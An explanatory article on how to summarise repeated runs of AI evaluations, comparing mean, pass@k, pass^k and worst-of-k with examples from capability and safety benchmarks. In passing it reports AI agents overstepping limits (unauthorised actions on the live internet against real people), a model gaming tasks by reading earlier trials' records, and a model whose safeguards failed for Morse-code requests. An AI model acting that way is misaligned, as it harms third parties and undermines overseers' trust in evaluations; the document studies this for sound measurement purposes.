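# Reporting the best, mean or worst of several evaluation runs

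## Why one evaluation gives several results

An evaluation of an AI model consists of a set of tasks and a method of grading what the model does. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs to fix, or harmful requests that the model should refuse, and the public usually sees the result as a single percentage. Developers use these percentages to advertise their models, while safety teams and governments use them to judge how much harm a model could do and whether it behaves safely. But a model that passes a task once may fail it the next time, even if neither the task nor the model has changed. Anyone who repeats an evaluation therefore gets several results and has to decide whether to publish the average, the best, the worst, or some other summary. These summaries can differ by tens of percentage points on the same data.

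### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it samples one, meaning that it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token. At any higher temperature, the model can give different answers to the same question because the software picks tokens at random.

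A model's answers can vary between runs even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

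The answers differ because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects that order. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. When the company's engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all thousand answers matched. Their version was slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate trial to do a job that the standard software finished in 26. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics processors also change the answers, most of all in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

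Feynman comes from Queens in both versions, and differences between short answers are often this harmless. They can matter more when an agent works on a long task. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and everything it has written or read so far affects its next step. A small difference near the start can therefore change everything after it.

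*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a case from a collection of 60,000 attempts at repairing software. The task was to add a feature to the Paginator class, a component of the web framework Django. Two attempts by the same model, at temperature 0, produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first attempt searched inside a single file, put the new code in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. The other searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully, found the right place and passed.

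A single case cannot prove that the wording caused the difference, but it is quite common for attempts to diverge early. For one coding model, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the typical pair of attempts at the model's usual temperature diverged at the fifth token, about half a percent of the way through. At temperature 0, the typical pair still diverged, but at the 56th token.

It is harder to find where an agent's attempts begin to differ in substance, and not just in wording. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) tried to do this for a working assistant that answers questions from product documentation. They asked it each of 739 questions ten times with the same settings, then traced each pair of attempts that ended in different answers back to the first step at which the agent had acted differently. In 43.9% of the pairs, that step was a search.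 The number of initial searches accounted for 20.1% on its own. For one question about usage reports, for example, the agent started with four searches in one attempt and three in another. Only 18.0% of the pairs had followed the same steps and differed just in the final text. The researchers acknowledge that the exact shares depend on the cut-offs they chose for counting two searches as different.

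If early choices cause most of the differences between runs, scores should vary more on tasks with more choices, and some evidence suggests they do. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office work in commercial web software, scores varied most on complex tasks that spanned several applications and least on simple operations within one.

### Attempts, runs and changes of set-up

An attempt is one try by the model at one task, from a fresh start. A run is one pass through the whole evaluation, with one attempt at each task, so ten runs of a 500-task evaluation contain 5,000 attempts. The literature uses these terms loosely. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) calls an attempt a "trial", while Gupta and colleagues call ten attempts at a single question "runs".

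Starting each run fresh matters because earlier runs can affect later ones. Anthropic reports that on some internal tasks its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left by earlier trials. Runs can also fail together for a shared reason. If a machine runs short of memory and spoils five attempts at once, the evaluator has only one observation, and it is about the machine.

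Repeated runs measure the variation between attempts only if the prompt, tools, computing resources, model version and temperature all stay the same, because changing any one of these can shift the score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a computer's command line, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points between its largest and smallest allocations of computing resources. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, one coding model solved an average of 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 to remove randomness may therefore measure a weaker system than the one people use.

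Changes of model version are harder to spot because the name may stay the same. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports tests of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The later version completed a simulated cyberattack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Pooling those ten attempts with attempts by the earlier version would average the results of two different models.

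### Two kinds of evaluation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful. In "The Last Ones", another of AISI's simulated attacks, an agent must complete a 32-step attack on an imitation of a small company's computer network, which no one is defending. The later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. AISI tracks such results to inform how governments prepare for advanced AI, and developers use such tests to decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, rates the model's cyber capability as "Critical", making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The company therefore strengthened its protections against harmful use of the model and tightened security around its internal copies.

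A safety-behaviour evaluation tests whether a model acts safely, regardless of what it is capable of. In the simplest version, the evaluator sends a harmful request and a grader checks whether the model refuses. Developers usually use the results to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI runs such tests without its outer layers of protection to check that the model's own behaviour meets the company's safety bar. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

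Refusals vary between attempts, much as software repairs do. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, and had another model grade every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one grade. One request for harmful instructions received three refusals, nine partial answers and eight answers graded as full compliance.

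Some of this variation comes from the set-up, since the twenty answers were generated at four different temperatures. But with the temperature fixed at 1.0, and only the random draw varying over five attempts, the share was still between 13% and 24%. The grader also adds some noise. For one model at temperature 0, Larsen attributes at least 9 of 81 changes of verdict to the grader alone. The variation was greatest for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where it is debatable what the model ought to do, and nearly absent for requests about self-harm. The four models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages may not apply to those.

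Large models can also take harmful actions in some attempts and not in others. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models and later found that in 10 of those attempts an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. An attempt picked at random would have had a 92% chance of containing no such action. Some of the variation is between models rather than between attempts, since 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions came from a single model.

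### Five tasks, four attempts each

To illustrate the problem of choosing a summary, suppose an evaluator runs a five-task evaluation four times without changing the set-up.

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | pass | 4 of 4 |
| B | pass | pass | fail | pass | 3 of 4 |
| C | pass | fail | pass | fail | 2 of 4 |
| D | fail | fail | fail | pass | 1 of 4 |
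| E | fail | fail | fail | fail | 0 of 4 |
| **Score of the run** | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 10 of 20 |

Ten of the twenty attempts passed, so the mean is 50%. The model solved four of the five tasks (rows) at least once, or 80%, and only task A every time, or 20%. The best run (column) scored 60% and the worst 40%. The best run scored below 80% because the model's successes at C and D fell in different runs, so no single run included all four of the tasks it solved at some point.

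The same twenty attempts support five headline results, from 20% to 80%, all arithmetically correct. The evaluator can't choose which to publish from the table alone, because it doesn't show whether a "pass" means that the model broke into a computer or that it refused to help someone else do so, or how many tries a user or an attacker would get.

Real data show the same ordering, though the spread is not always as wide. The documentation assistant that Gupta and colleagues studied found the right page for 69.4% of questions in at least one of ten attempts, for 61.5% on average, and for 50.9% in all ten. These figures cover only finding the page; the researchers graded the answers separately. The assistant therefore found the right page every time for about half of the questions and never for about three in ten. For the remaining 18.5%, the outcome varied between attempts, as it did for three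 out of five tasks in the invented table.

The mean does not show this difference. If the model had passed each of the five tasks in exactly two of its four attempts, the mean would still be 50%, but the share solved at least once would be 100% and the share solved every time would be zero. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which presents the US standards agency's guide to evaluation statistics, gives a real example. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same word problem, and more of the variation in their results was between questions.

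### The quantity and the estimate

The table records the results of twenty attempts, but an evaluator usually wants to know how the model would behave over the thousands of attempts that people will make once they can use it. For a single task, that depends on the per-attempt rate, the probability that any one attempt succeeds. Evaluators can only estimate this rate from the attempts they have made, and a handful of attempts gives a rough estimate.

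The model failed task E in all four attempts. A model that succeeds at such a task one time in four would still fail four times running in nearly a third of cases, so four failures are weak evidence that the model can't do the task. Four passes on task A are equally weak evidence that the model always succeeds, because a model that fails one time in four would pass all four attempts just as often. Ten attempts give better evidence, but it is still far from conclusive. Six successes in ten at "The Last Ones" suggest a rate of 60%, but a model with a true rate of 40% would do at least that well about one time in six.

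The uncertainty in a result also depends on which tasks the evaluator wants to generalize to. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. More attempts at tasks A to E would give a precise estimate of how the model does on those five tasks. They would help much less in estimating how it does on similar tasks, because that requires testing it on more tasks.

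For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer to a harmful request agreed with the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time when the samples came from all four temperatures, and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.0. The verdict is itself a summary of many answers, and the evaluator chooses how to make it. If the evaluator goes by majority, a request that the model refuses nineteen times and answers once counts as refused.

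## At least one success, average success and success every time

A majority vote hides the answer that appears once in twenty attempts. Three other summaries, all common in published evaluations, can reveal it. Each starts from a task's per-attempt rate, written p below, and assumes that attempts are independent.

A single attempt succeeds with probability p. All of k attempts succeed with probability p^k (p multiplied by itself k times). All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The evaluator works out one of these quantities for every task and then averages over the tasks:

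- the mean, or pass@1, is the average of p;
- pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k;
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the average of p^k.

For a task with a 75% success rate, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%. All three measures are equal when k is 1. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) pair pass@k with the question "Can retries rescue the task?" and pass^k with "Is success consistently reproducible?"

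### Where the measures came from

Pass@k comes from research on models that write code. Researchers mostly graded such models by comparing each program with a reference solution, which works badly because different programs can do the same job. In 2019 Kulal and colleagues ran the programs against tests instead. They generated k programs for each problem, counted the problem as solved if any of the k passed, and reported the share of problems solved.

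Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted this measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* and gave it the form that most researchers now use. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with about eight tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with 100. The problems varied widely in difficulty, and Codex's success rates per attempt on three examples in the paper were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts, it would almost certainly solve the first two and would have about a 39% chance of solving the third.

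Chen and colleagues also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one mid-sized version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied programs, which makes it more likely that at least one is correct. Measuring both at a single temperature will therefore understate the model's best result on at least one of them.

Pass^k came five years after pass@k and was designed for customer service. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested agents that handle requests for an imaginary shop or airline, such as returning a water bottle or changing a flight. A second model plays the customer. At the end, a program checks that the company's database matches the one correct final state and that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The researchers accepted pass@k for work like coding, where more attempts help in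 the "discovery" of a solution. They proposed pass^k because a company that serves millions of customers needs the agent to get the same request right every time.

GPT-4o, the best model tested, completed 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation between runs presumably came from the customer's phrasing. That makes it a suitable test of reliability, since real customers also phrase the same problem differently.

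### Estimating them from a limited number of attempts

The definitions use the true success rate p, which is unknown. An evaluator who wants pass@5 could make five attempts at each task and note whether any succeeded, as Kulal and colleagues did, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues made more than k attempts, 200 per problem for values of k up to 100, and used all of them to estimate pass@k.

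Suppose that c out of n attempts succeeded, and imagine picking k of the n at random. The number of different sets of k attempts is C(n, k), read "n choose k". A set contains no success only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such sets. The share of sets with at least one success is therefore

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

A set contains nothing but successes if all its members come from the c successes, so the same reasoning gives

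pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k).

The evaluator calculates the estimate for each task and averages the results. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they would be right on average over many repetitions of the evaluation. This is because any k of the n independent attempts are themselves k independent attempts, so each set of k has the right chance of containing a success, and the average over all the sets has the right expected value.

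With ten attempts, three successes and k = 5, there are 252 possible sets of five attempts, of which 21 contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. Putting the observed success rate of 3/10 straight into the definition gives a lower figure, 1 − 0.7^5, or 0.832. This shortcut amounts to putting each attempt back before drawing the next, so the same failure can appear several times in one set. For pass^k, the shortcut gives a figure that is too high. If seven of the ten attempts had succeeded, the estimate of pass^5 would be 21/252, or 0.083, while the shortcut would give 0.7^5, or 0.168.

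These errors don't cancel out over many evaluations, because p^k is convex when k is 2 or more: its curve bends upwards, so the average of its heights at two points is greater than its height midway between them. Take a task with a true success rate of 50%, two attempts and k = 2. The true pass^2 is 0.25. The observed rate will be 0 a quarter of the time, 0.5 half of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. Squaring those rates gives 0, 0.25 and 1, with a weighted average of 0.375. The counting formula gives 1 when both attempts succeed and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.25. The chance of total failure, (1 − p)^k, is also convex, so the shortcut overestimates it on average and makes pass@k too low. In this example, the shortcut's pass@2 averages 0.625, while the true value is 0.75.

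The bias shrinks as n grows, but it can still matter at current sample sizes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces Thinkingbox, a test of agents on business tasks, uses 20 attempts per task. It calculates pass@k with the counting formula and pass^k with the shortcut. If an agent completes a task in 10 of the 20 attempts, the shortcut gives a pass^4 of 6.3%, while counting gives 4.3%.

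The counting formulas need at least k attempts per task, and their estimates can be imprecise even though they are unbiased. When n equals k, all the attempts form a single set, so each task scores either 0 or 1. For the five invented tasks in the previous section, with four attempts each, the formulas give pass@k values of 50%, 67%, 75% and 80% as k goes from 1 to 4, and pass^k values of 50%, 33%, 25% and 20%. At k = 4, pass@k is the share of tasks with at least one success, and pass^k is the share with no failures.

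### Why the mean does not fix the other two

Suppose two evaluations each have a mean of 50%. In one, the model has a 50% chance of passing each task on any attempt, so pass@4 is 94% and pass^4 is 6%. In the other, the model always passes half of the tasks and never passes the rest, so pass@4 and pass^4 are both 50%.

For a mean pass rate of m, pass@k can lie anywhere between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k, and pass^k anywhere between m^k and m, depending on how much the rates differ between tasks. The two measures are furthest apart when every task has the same rate. Anthropic warns that by k = 10 they "tell opposite stories", with pass@k near 100% and pass^k near zero. That is true of a task with a middling pass rate, but if the model always or never passes each task in an evaluation, both measures equal m at every k.

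Raising a published average to the k-th power is therefore a mistake. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent with a success rate of 20% on three-quarters of the tasks and 80% on the remaining quarter, for a mean of 35%. Raising 0.35 to the fourth power gives a pass^4 of 1.5%, but the true figure is 10%, nearly all of it from the easier quarter. Applying the pass@k formula to the mean gives a pass@4 of 82%, against a true 69%.

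This error is in the opposite direction to the shortcut's, although convexity causes both. Using the shortcut on each task pushes pass^k up and pass@k down, because chance makes the observed success rates more spread out than the true ones. Averaging the rates across tasks before taking the power removes the real differences between tasks, so pass^k comes out too low and pass@k too high.

The results that made the two measures known show how large the second error can be. Codex scored 28.8% on a single attempt, so the formula would predict a pass@100 of almost 100%, but Chen and colleagues measured 70.2%. GPT-4o scored 61% on the shop tasks, so the formula would predict a pass^8 of 2%, but Yao and colleagues plotted a value not far below 25%. The predictions were off because Codex had almost no chance of solving some problems and GPT-4o handled some requests correctly almost every time.

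The mean and pass@k can move in opposite directions. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) examines models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that here rewards correct answers. Before training, one model solved each of two mathematics competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. Afterwards, it solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The mean over this pair rose from 11% to 41%. If these observed rates are the true rates, pass@20 fell from about 90% to 50%, because twenty attempts would usually have solved each problem before training but solve only one of them afterwards. The paper proves that, at a given mean, any spread in success rates across tasks lowers pass@k, and that the loss grows with k, because at a high k the only tasks still unsolved are those with rates near zero.

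*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar mismatches between ways of generating text from the same model. On a set of mathematics problems, two methods had the same mean, 52.8%, but their pass@k was 87.5% and 85.1%. On HumanEval, the means of two methods differed by 14 points (58.4% and 72.5%), but their pass@k was almost the same (90.3% and 90.5%).

### Gaps measured in 2026

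*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a clinical benchmark, shows the whole pattern on recent models. Agents answer questions by searching a database of hospital records. Half of the 2,016 questions can be answered from the records. The other half are close copies with one condition changed so that the records no longer support an answer, and the agent must discover this and decline to answer. The researchers ran each model four times. The table compares their results with predictions calculated from each model's first-run score using the power formulas.

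| Model | First run | pass@4, measured | pass@4, predicted | pass^4, measured | pass^4, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 83.9% | 99% | 58.3% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 82.4% | 99% | 44.5% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11% | 20.5% | 38% | 5.2% | under 0.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3% | 8.4% | 13% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

Gemini and GPT-5.4 have almost the same pass@4, but Gemini's pass^4 is nearly 14 points higher. Of the questions each model answered correctly at least once in four attempts, Gemini answered about 70% correctly every time, and GPT-5.4 a little over half. Qwen3-235B answered a fifth of all the questions correctly at least once, and only a quarter of those every time.

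The predictions are off in the expected direction for all four models, though for three of them part of the error comes from mixing temperatures. Those three each had two runs at temperature 0 and two at 0.6, while GPT-5.4 had the same settings in all four runs. Runs at temperature 0 tend to agree with each other, which would raise pass^4 and lower pass@4. Qiao and colleagues therefore present the figures as a summary of these particular runs, not as estimates for any one temperature. The mixture of temperatures can't be the main explanation, because GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern.

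Longer tasks lower the mean, but their effect on consistency is harder to establish. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) ran ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks. Their mean score was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more. By the limits given above, pass^3 could be from 44% to 76% on the shortest tasks and from 14% to 52% on the longest, so it could have fallen by much more than the mean or by much less.

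The paper defines a "reliability decay curve" in terms of pass^k, which would measure consistency across runs, but it then ranks models for reliability by their mean score on the longest tasks. That ranking is still informative, because GLM-4.5 Air had the highest mean on short tasks (94.9%) but came only fourth on the longest (66.7%). But the mean can't distinguish a model that always completes the same two-thirds of the long tasks from a less consistent one that completes each of them two times in three.

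Khanal and colleagues also compare the fall with a simple model in which every step carries the same independent risk of failure. If a long task were equivalent to four short ones, Qwen3 30B's 75.8% success rate on short tasks would become 0.758^4, or 33%, on long ones. It scored 22.2%. The prediction is too low because it raises an average to a power, which ignores differences between the short tasks. Correcting this would widen the gap and strengthen the researchers' case. They suggest that errors persist because an agent that has formed a wrong idea tends to stick to it. Alternatively, the long tasks may have been harder at each step. The time a task takes a human was also a poor guide to difficulty for some kinds of work. Between short and long tasks, partial-credit scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but barely changed on document processing.

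The paper's introduction gives GPT-4o's τ-bench result as 25% "pass@8", but this should be pass^8. The two symbols are easy to confuse because they differ by only one character, but pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds, while pass^8 is the chance that all eight do. The error is easy to catch by comparing the result with the mean success rate, because pass@8 can never be lower than the mean.

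### Scores that are not pass or fail

Many evaluations score each answer instead of marking it pass or fail. In HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, a model replies to 5,000 realistic health conversations, and another model scores each reply against criteria that doctors helped to write. OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.60. A good average can hide the occasional dangerous answer, so OpenAI also reported a worst-of-k score, which is the lowest score expected among k replies to the same conversation, averaged over conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case performance on HealthBench drops by a third. The size of the drop depends on k, since the lowest of sixteen scores will usually be worse than the lowest of two.

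*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) describes the calculation for a similar test. The researchers collected ten answers to each of 60 medical cases, drew k of the ten scores at random without replacement, kept the lowest, and averaged over the cases. An evaluator can remove the randomness of the draw by averaging over every possible set of k scores, as the estimator for pass^k does. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.6. Of the six possible pairs, the lower score is 0.2 in three, 0.6 in two and 0.7 in one, so worst-of-2, the average of these lower scores, is 0.42. Worst-of-4 is the lowest of all four scores, 0.2.

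When every score is 0 or 1, the average lowest score across sets of k attempts is pass^k, because the lowest score in a set is 1 only if all k attempts pass. The average highest score is pass@k, because the highest score in a set is 1 if at least one attempt passes.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) uses three other summaries of poor performance: the lowest score in any run, the average of the worst fifth of runs, and the share of runs that reach a fixed score such as 0.9. The lowest score can fall but not rise as the evaluator adds runs, so it is comparable only between models with the same number of runs. The average of the worst fifth depends much less on the number of runs. The share of runs that reach a fixed score is closer to the mean than to pass^k, which the paper compares it to, because it is an average of pass-or-fail results. A model that reaches 0.9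 in half of its runs gets 50%, however many runs there are.

### Does pass@k only reward repetition?

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, objects to pass@k altogether. He compares a model to a twenty-sided die that "passes" when it lands on one chosen face. The die passes only 5% of the time, but its pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. Brooker calls the measure "exponentially forgiving" and argues that some value of k will make anything look good. He thinks pass^k is a much better measure for people who use agents, because someone who gets one good result in ten attempts concludes that the product is junk, and someone whose job has several steps needs all of them to work.

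The comparison with a die is slightly unfair, because a die has the same chance on every throw, whereas a model's success rate varies from task to task and may be close to zero on many. Codex reached only 70% with a hundred attempts, and Qwen3-32B only 8% with four. A high pass@k on difficult programming problems shows that the model can produce solutions that random guessing would be unlikely to find in any number of attempts. The comparison is fair for questions with guessable answers, since random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions gives a pass@10 of 94%.

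Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle, which already knows the tests, pick the best of k programs. Whether the number is useful therefore depends on whether the user has something like that oracle. In their experiments, a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one program each, and 77.5% with 100 programs per problem and the tests to choose between them. When the researchers instead chose the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, without running the tests, it solved 44.5%, so most of the gain from the other 99 programs depended on having a way to recognise the right one.

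Brooker accepts much of this, but considers pass@k reasonable where the tasks are simple, the evaluator is reliable and no person has to sort through the failures. Computer-checkable mathematical proofs and software with a good set of tests can meet these conditions. The section on dangerous capabilities covers whether someone misusing a model can recognise a success. Pass@k is also useful for checking the evaluation itself. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is usually broken.

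Even when a success can be recognised, a failed attempt may do lasting damage. In one τ-bench conversation, a customer wanted to exchange two items, and the shop's rules allowed only one exchange per order. GPT-4o exchanged only the first item, which left no way to exchange the second. A real shop could not reset the database and try again as the evaluator could.

Pass^k has the opposite weakness, because a large enough k makes almost any model look bad. A model that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has a pass^100 of 37%. That figure is right for a company that needs a hundred orders in a row to go through without a mistake, but far too strict for a person who makes one request and can ask again if the answer is wrong.

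## Why the same measure can reassure in one test and alarm in another

Pass^k is a strict standard only when a pass is the outcome we want. The invented five-task evaluation had a pass^4 of 20%, or one task in five. If a pass meant refusing a harmful request, this result would be alarming, because the model failed to refuse each of the other four requests at least once. If a pass meant breaking into a computer, 20% would seem fairly reassuring, even though the model broke into four of the five computers at least once.

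An evaluator can avoid this confusion by first naming the event the test should warn about, here called the feared event. This is the model's success in a dangerous-capability evaluation and its failure to act safely in a safety-behaviour evaluation.

### The case for counting a single occurrence

The argument for a cautious measure starts from the feared event and adds three premises. One is that the world will offer the model many chances. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put this in a formula. Suppose that people send a model n queries and that query i has probability p_i of producing the feared behaviour. The probability that at least one query produces it is

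1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

If all the queries have the same probability p, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is the pass@k formula with n in place of k. Very small probabilities therefore matter when n is large. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model will give one harmful answer a day on average, and has a 63% chance of giving at least one on any given day.

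The argument also assumes that a single occurrence does serious harm. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) defends this assumption for agents that do office work. In one task, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting about putting an employee on an improvement plan, and the agent must keep the reason out of a calendar the whole company can read. A company can't easily undo such a disclosure, so *BARC-Bench* counts even one violation in five attempts as a failure.

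This is the premise most likely to be false in a given case. If each failure does a little harm and the harms add up, as with an assistant that is occasionally rude, the number of failures matters more than whether any occur. Multiplying the mean failure rate by the number of conversations gives the number of failures.

The last premise is that underestimating a danger is worse than overestimating it. Jones and colleagues single out underestimates because they give developers a false sense of security. Researchers have the same concern about dangerous-capability evaluations. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk. Apollo Research's *We need a science of evals* likewise argues that evaluators need to bring out a model's maximal capabilities,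 not its average ones.

If all these premises hold, the right measure is the probability that the feared event happens at least once in the number of attempts that will be made in the real world.

### One measure applied to opposite events

For a dangerous capability, this measure is pass@k, with k set to the attempt budget. For safe conduct, it leads to pass^k. Let s be the probability that the model acts safely in one attempt, and u = 1 − s the probability that it acts unsafely. Then

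pass^k for safe conduct = s^k = (1 − u)^k = 1 − [1 − (1 − u)^k].

The expression in square brackets is pass@k for unsafe acts, the probability of at least one unsafe act in k attempts. Pass^k for safe conduct is one minus that probability. An evaluator who reports pass@k for dangerous success and pass^k for safe conduct is therefore applying the same measure to two opposite events.

The identity holds even if the attempts aren't independent, because "every attempt was safe" and "at least one attempt was unsafe" are opposites. It also holds exactly for the counting estimates, because any set of k attempts either is entirely safe or contains at least one unsafe act.

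Li and colleagues' results can be read as reassuring or alarming. An attempt counted as safe if the agent did the job without harm or stopped to ask the user. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of the 110 tasks and committed at least one violation on the other 27.3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was always safe on 37.3% of tasks, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 9.1%. The researchers kept only tasks that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed, so these figures aren't estimates of how often agents fail in ordinary office work.

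The table applies three summaries to the invented evaluation, treating it first as a test of dangerous capability and then as a test of safe behaviour. Each percentage is the rate that the summary implies, of harmful successes in the capability test and of unsafe acts in the behaviour test.

| Summary of four attempts | Dangerous capability (a pass is a harmful success) | Safety behaviour (a pass is safe conduct) |
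|---|---|---|
| Best: at least one pass | 80%, the cautious measure | 20%, understates the danger |
| Mean | 50%, understates the danger | 50%, understates the danger |
| Worst: every attempt must pass | 20%, understates the danger | 80%, the cautious measure |

"Best" means most capable in the middle column and safest in the right-hand column. A developer that reports the best of four attempts is therefore being cautious in the first kind of test but overstating its model's safety in the second.

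The cautious measure is the highest of the three figures, so every error in the table is an understatement. But for someone who will make only one attempt, the mean is the right measure, and each of the other two summaries overstates the danger in one column and understates it in the other. Requiring every attempt to pass then understates the danger of a capability (20% instead of 50%) and overstates the danger of unsafe behaviour (80% instead of 50%).

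Published work sometimes uses the flattering version. *HardSecBench* (2026), a test of models that write code for designing hardware, reports pass@k both for whether the code works and for whether it is secure. If one of five versions meets a security requirement, the model gets full marks for that requirement at k = 5. As with working code, that makes sense only if the user can test all five versions and pick out the secure one. The paper presents pass@k as a way to measure stability across samples, but it is not suited to this because one secure version in five earns the same mark as five.

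### Errors that repetition leaves in place

The cautious measure covers only repeated attempts with the same set-up, so it can still greatly underestimate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several. Most of the increase came from the change of set-up. Further training can also raise a model's success rate, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that pass@k does not predict the size of that increase or set an upper limit on it.

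Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations establish only lower bounds on capability, while Redwood Research defines evaluations as tests meant to give an upper bound. They disagree less about misuse by people. Redwood Research argues that a testing team can stand in for likely attackers if it has more labour and skill than they do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but think current evaluations very probably miss some capabilities that attackers could find.

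Tests of safe behaviour have the same limitation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement by AI researchers, mentions a model that consistently gave dangerous instructions when people wrote to it in Morse code. Nobody discovered this until after the model's release. Evaluators would not have found it no matter how many times they repeated the same requests in plain English.

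Grading errors can also make the cautious measure overstate how often a model is unsafe. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 2% of safe answers as unsafe. Over ten attempts, it will mark at least one answer unsafe for 18% of the requests that the model always handles safely. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) therefore propose counting an attack as successful only if all k verdicts are "harmful". This removes chance verdicts, but if each verdict is on a new answer, it also removes attacks that work only some of the time, which can still do harm. It would be better to grade each answer several times, settle on one verdict for it, and then check whether any of the answers was harmful.

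### Misuse detectors

A misuse detector is a program or model that reads requests and flags the harmful ones. The evaluator should judge it by its worst attempt because the feared event is a failure, even though detecting misuse is a capability, which one might expect to judge by the best attempt.

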